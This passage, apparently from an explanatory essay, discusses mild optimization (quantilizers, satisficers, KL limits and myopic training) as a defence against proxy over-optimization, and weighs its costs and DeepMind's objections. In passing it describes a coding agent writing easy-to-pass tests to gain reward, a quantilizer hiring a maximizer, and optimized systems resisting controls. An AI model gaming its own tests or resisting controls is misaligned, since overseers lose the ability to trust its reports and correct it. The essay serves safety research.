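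How demanding this is depends on the numbers. Suppose true rewards have a maximum of 1, the threshold is 0.5, the term for maximizing an arbitrary goal is 0.01, and the agent can bring about any given outcome with a probability of one in a million. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which developers could easily supply. The paper is much more pessimistic because it assumes that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that a proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. A second version of the theorem allows some generalization between similar outcomes, but only in a simplified form.

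### Finding the limit without seeing the target

One objection to mild optimization is that nobody can find the point where performance on the true goal peaks without measuring that goal. A developer who could measure it easily wouldn't need a proxy.

For learned rewards, a cautious guess at the stopping point sacrifices little, since stopping at half the peak's KL still gives more than 90% of the peak gain. The rules based on reliability also require some measurements of the target, but mostly on ordinary outputs, where mistakes are less dangerous. Neither point covers heavy-tailed errors or sudden changes in behaviour, which may not show up in ordinary outputs or at low optimization pressure. A cap on how much more likely any event can become still holds in those cases, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

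### When the base distribution is unsafe or too weak

A cap multiplies the risk already in the base distribution. If 1% of ordinary actions are disastrous, choosing from the top 1% provides no protection, because every action chosen could be a disaster. MIRI also warns about situations where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. The benefits may balance the harm in the base distribution, but a quantilizer can keep or multiply the harm while losing the benefits.

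The base distribution can also contain few or none of the results people want. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and causes a disaster once in a million. With best-of-10,000 sampling, the chance that at least one attempt solves the problem is 63%, and the chance of a disaster is at most 1%. If solutions were as rare as disasters, any cap loose enough to make a solution likely could make a disaster just as likely. This is a serious limitation for tasks that people don't know how to do, where AI might be most valuable.

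Developers can improve the base model so that good answers are common enough for light selection to find. They then have to check the new base model for disastrous answers, and if they improved it by optimizing another proxy, that training has the same problem.

A quantilizer might also build or hire a maximizer to do the job for it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if delegating to a maximizer is very unusual in the base distribution. This reply is less reassuring if the base distribution comes from programmers who routinely hand work to AI agents.

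### What restraint costs

Developers who limit optimization may lose customers to competitors who don't. But past the point where the product is best, more optimization makes it worse, so limiting it can also be a competitive advantage. This seems to have been true when Google cut back its mobile search ads, though Google had spent months measuring the long-run effect. The advantage is smaller when customers judge a product by the proxy, as in the user trials of the sycophantic GPT-4o, or when failures are too rare for most customers to encounter.

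Adding a limit later may be harder than starting with one. Maier and colleagues argue that optimizing AI systems for performance and autonomy favours systems that resist controls, because controls rule out some high-scoring behaviour. On their account, limiting optimization keeps this risk under control.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind is sceptical of limiting the amount of optimization. The paper discusses quantilizers and *satisficers*, which accept the first option above a threshold. Both restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, including the parts that cause no problems, so the company expects them to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

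Limiting optimization would have sacrificed large real improvements on reused image benchmarks and in coding models, but little in the traffic and glucose simulators. DeepMind's objection also concerns limits on how an AI system plans while in use, whereas developers already limit optimization during training with KL penalties and early stopping.

A limit can also apply to only some kinds of optimization. Taylor suggested quantilizers that only have to keep their impact low within a chosen domain. DeepMind discusses *myopic training*, in which an agent gets no reward for the later consequences of an action. For example, a coding agent that writes both the tests and the program can get more reward by writing tests that are easy to pass. Under myopic training, a human or AI overseer rewards the tests according to how useful they look, so the agent gains nothing if its program later passes them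 easily.

This also has a drawback, since a simple version could leave agents unable to make long-term plans. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, researchers had not tested most of these methods in frontier AI systems, though myopic training with an overseer's approval was a notable exception.
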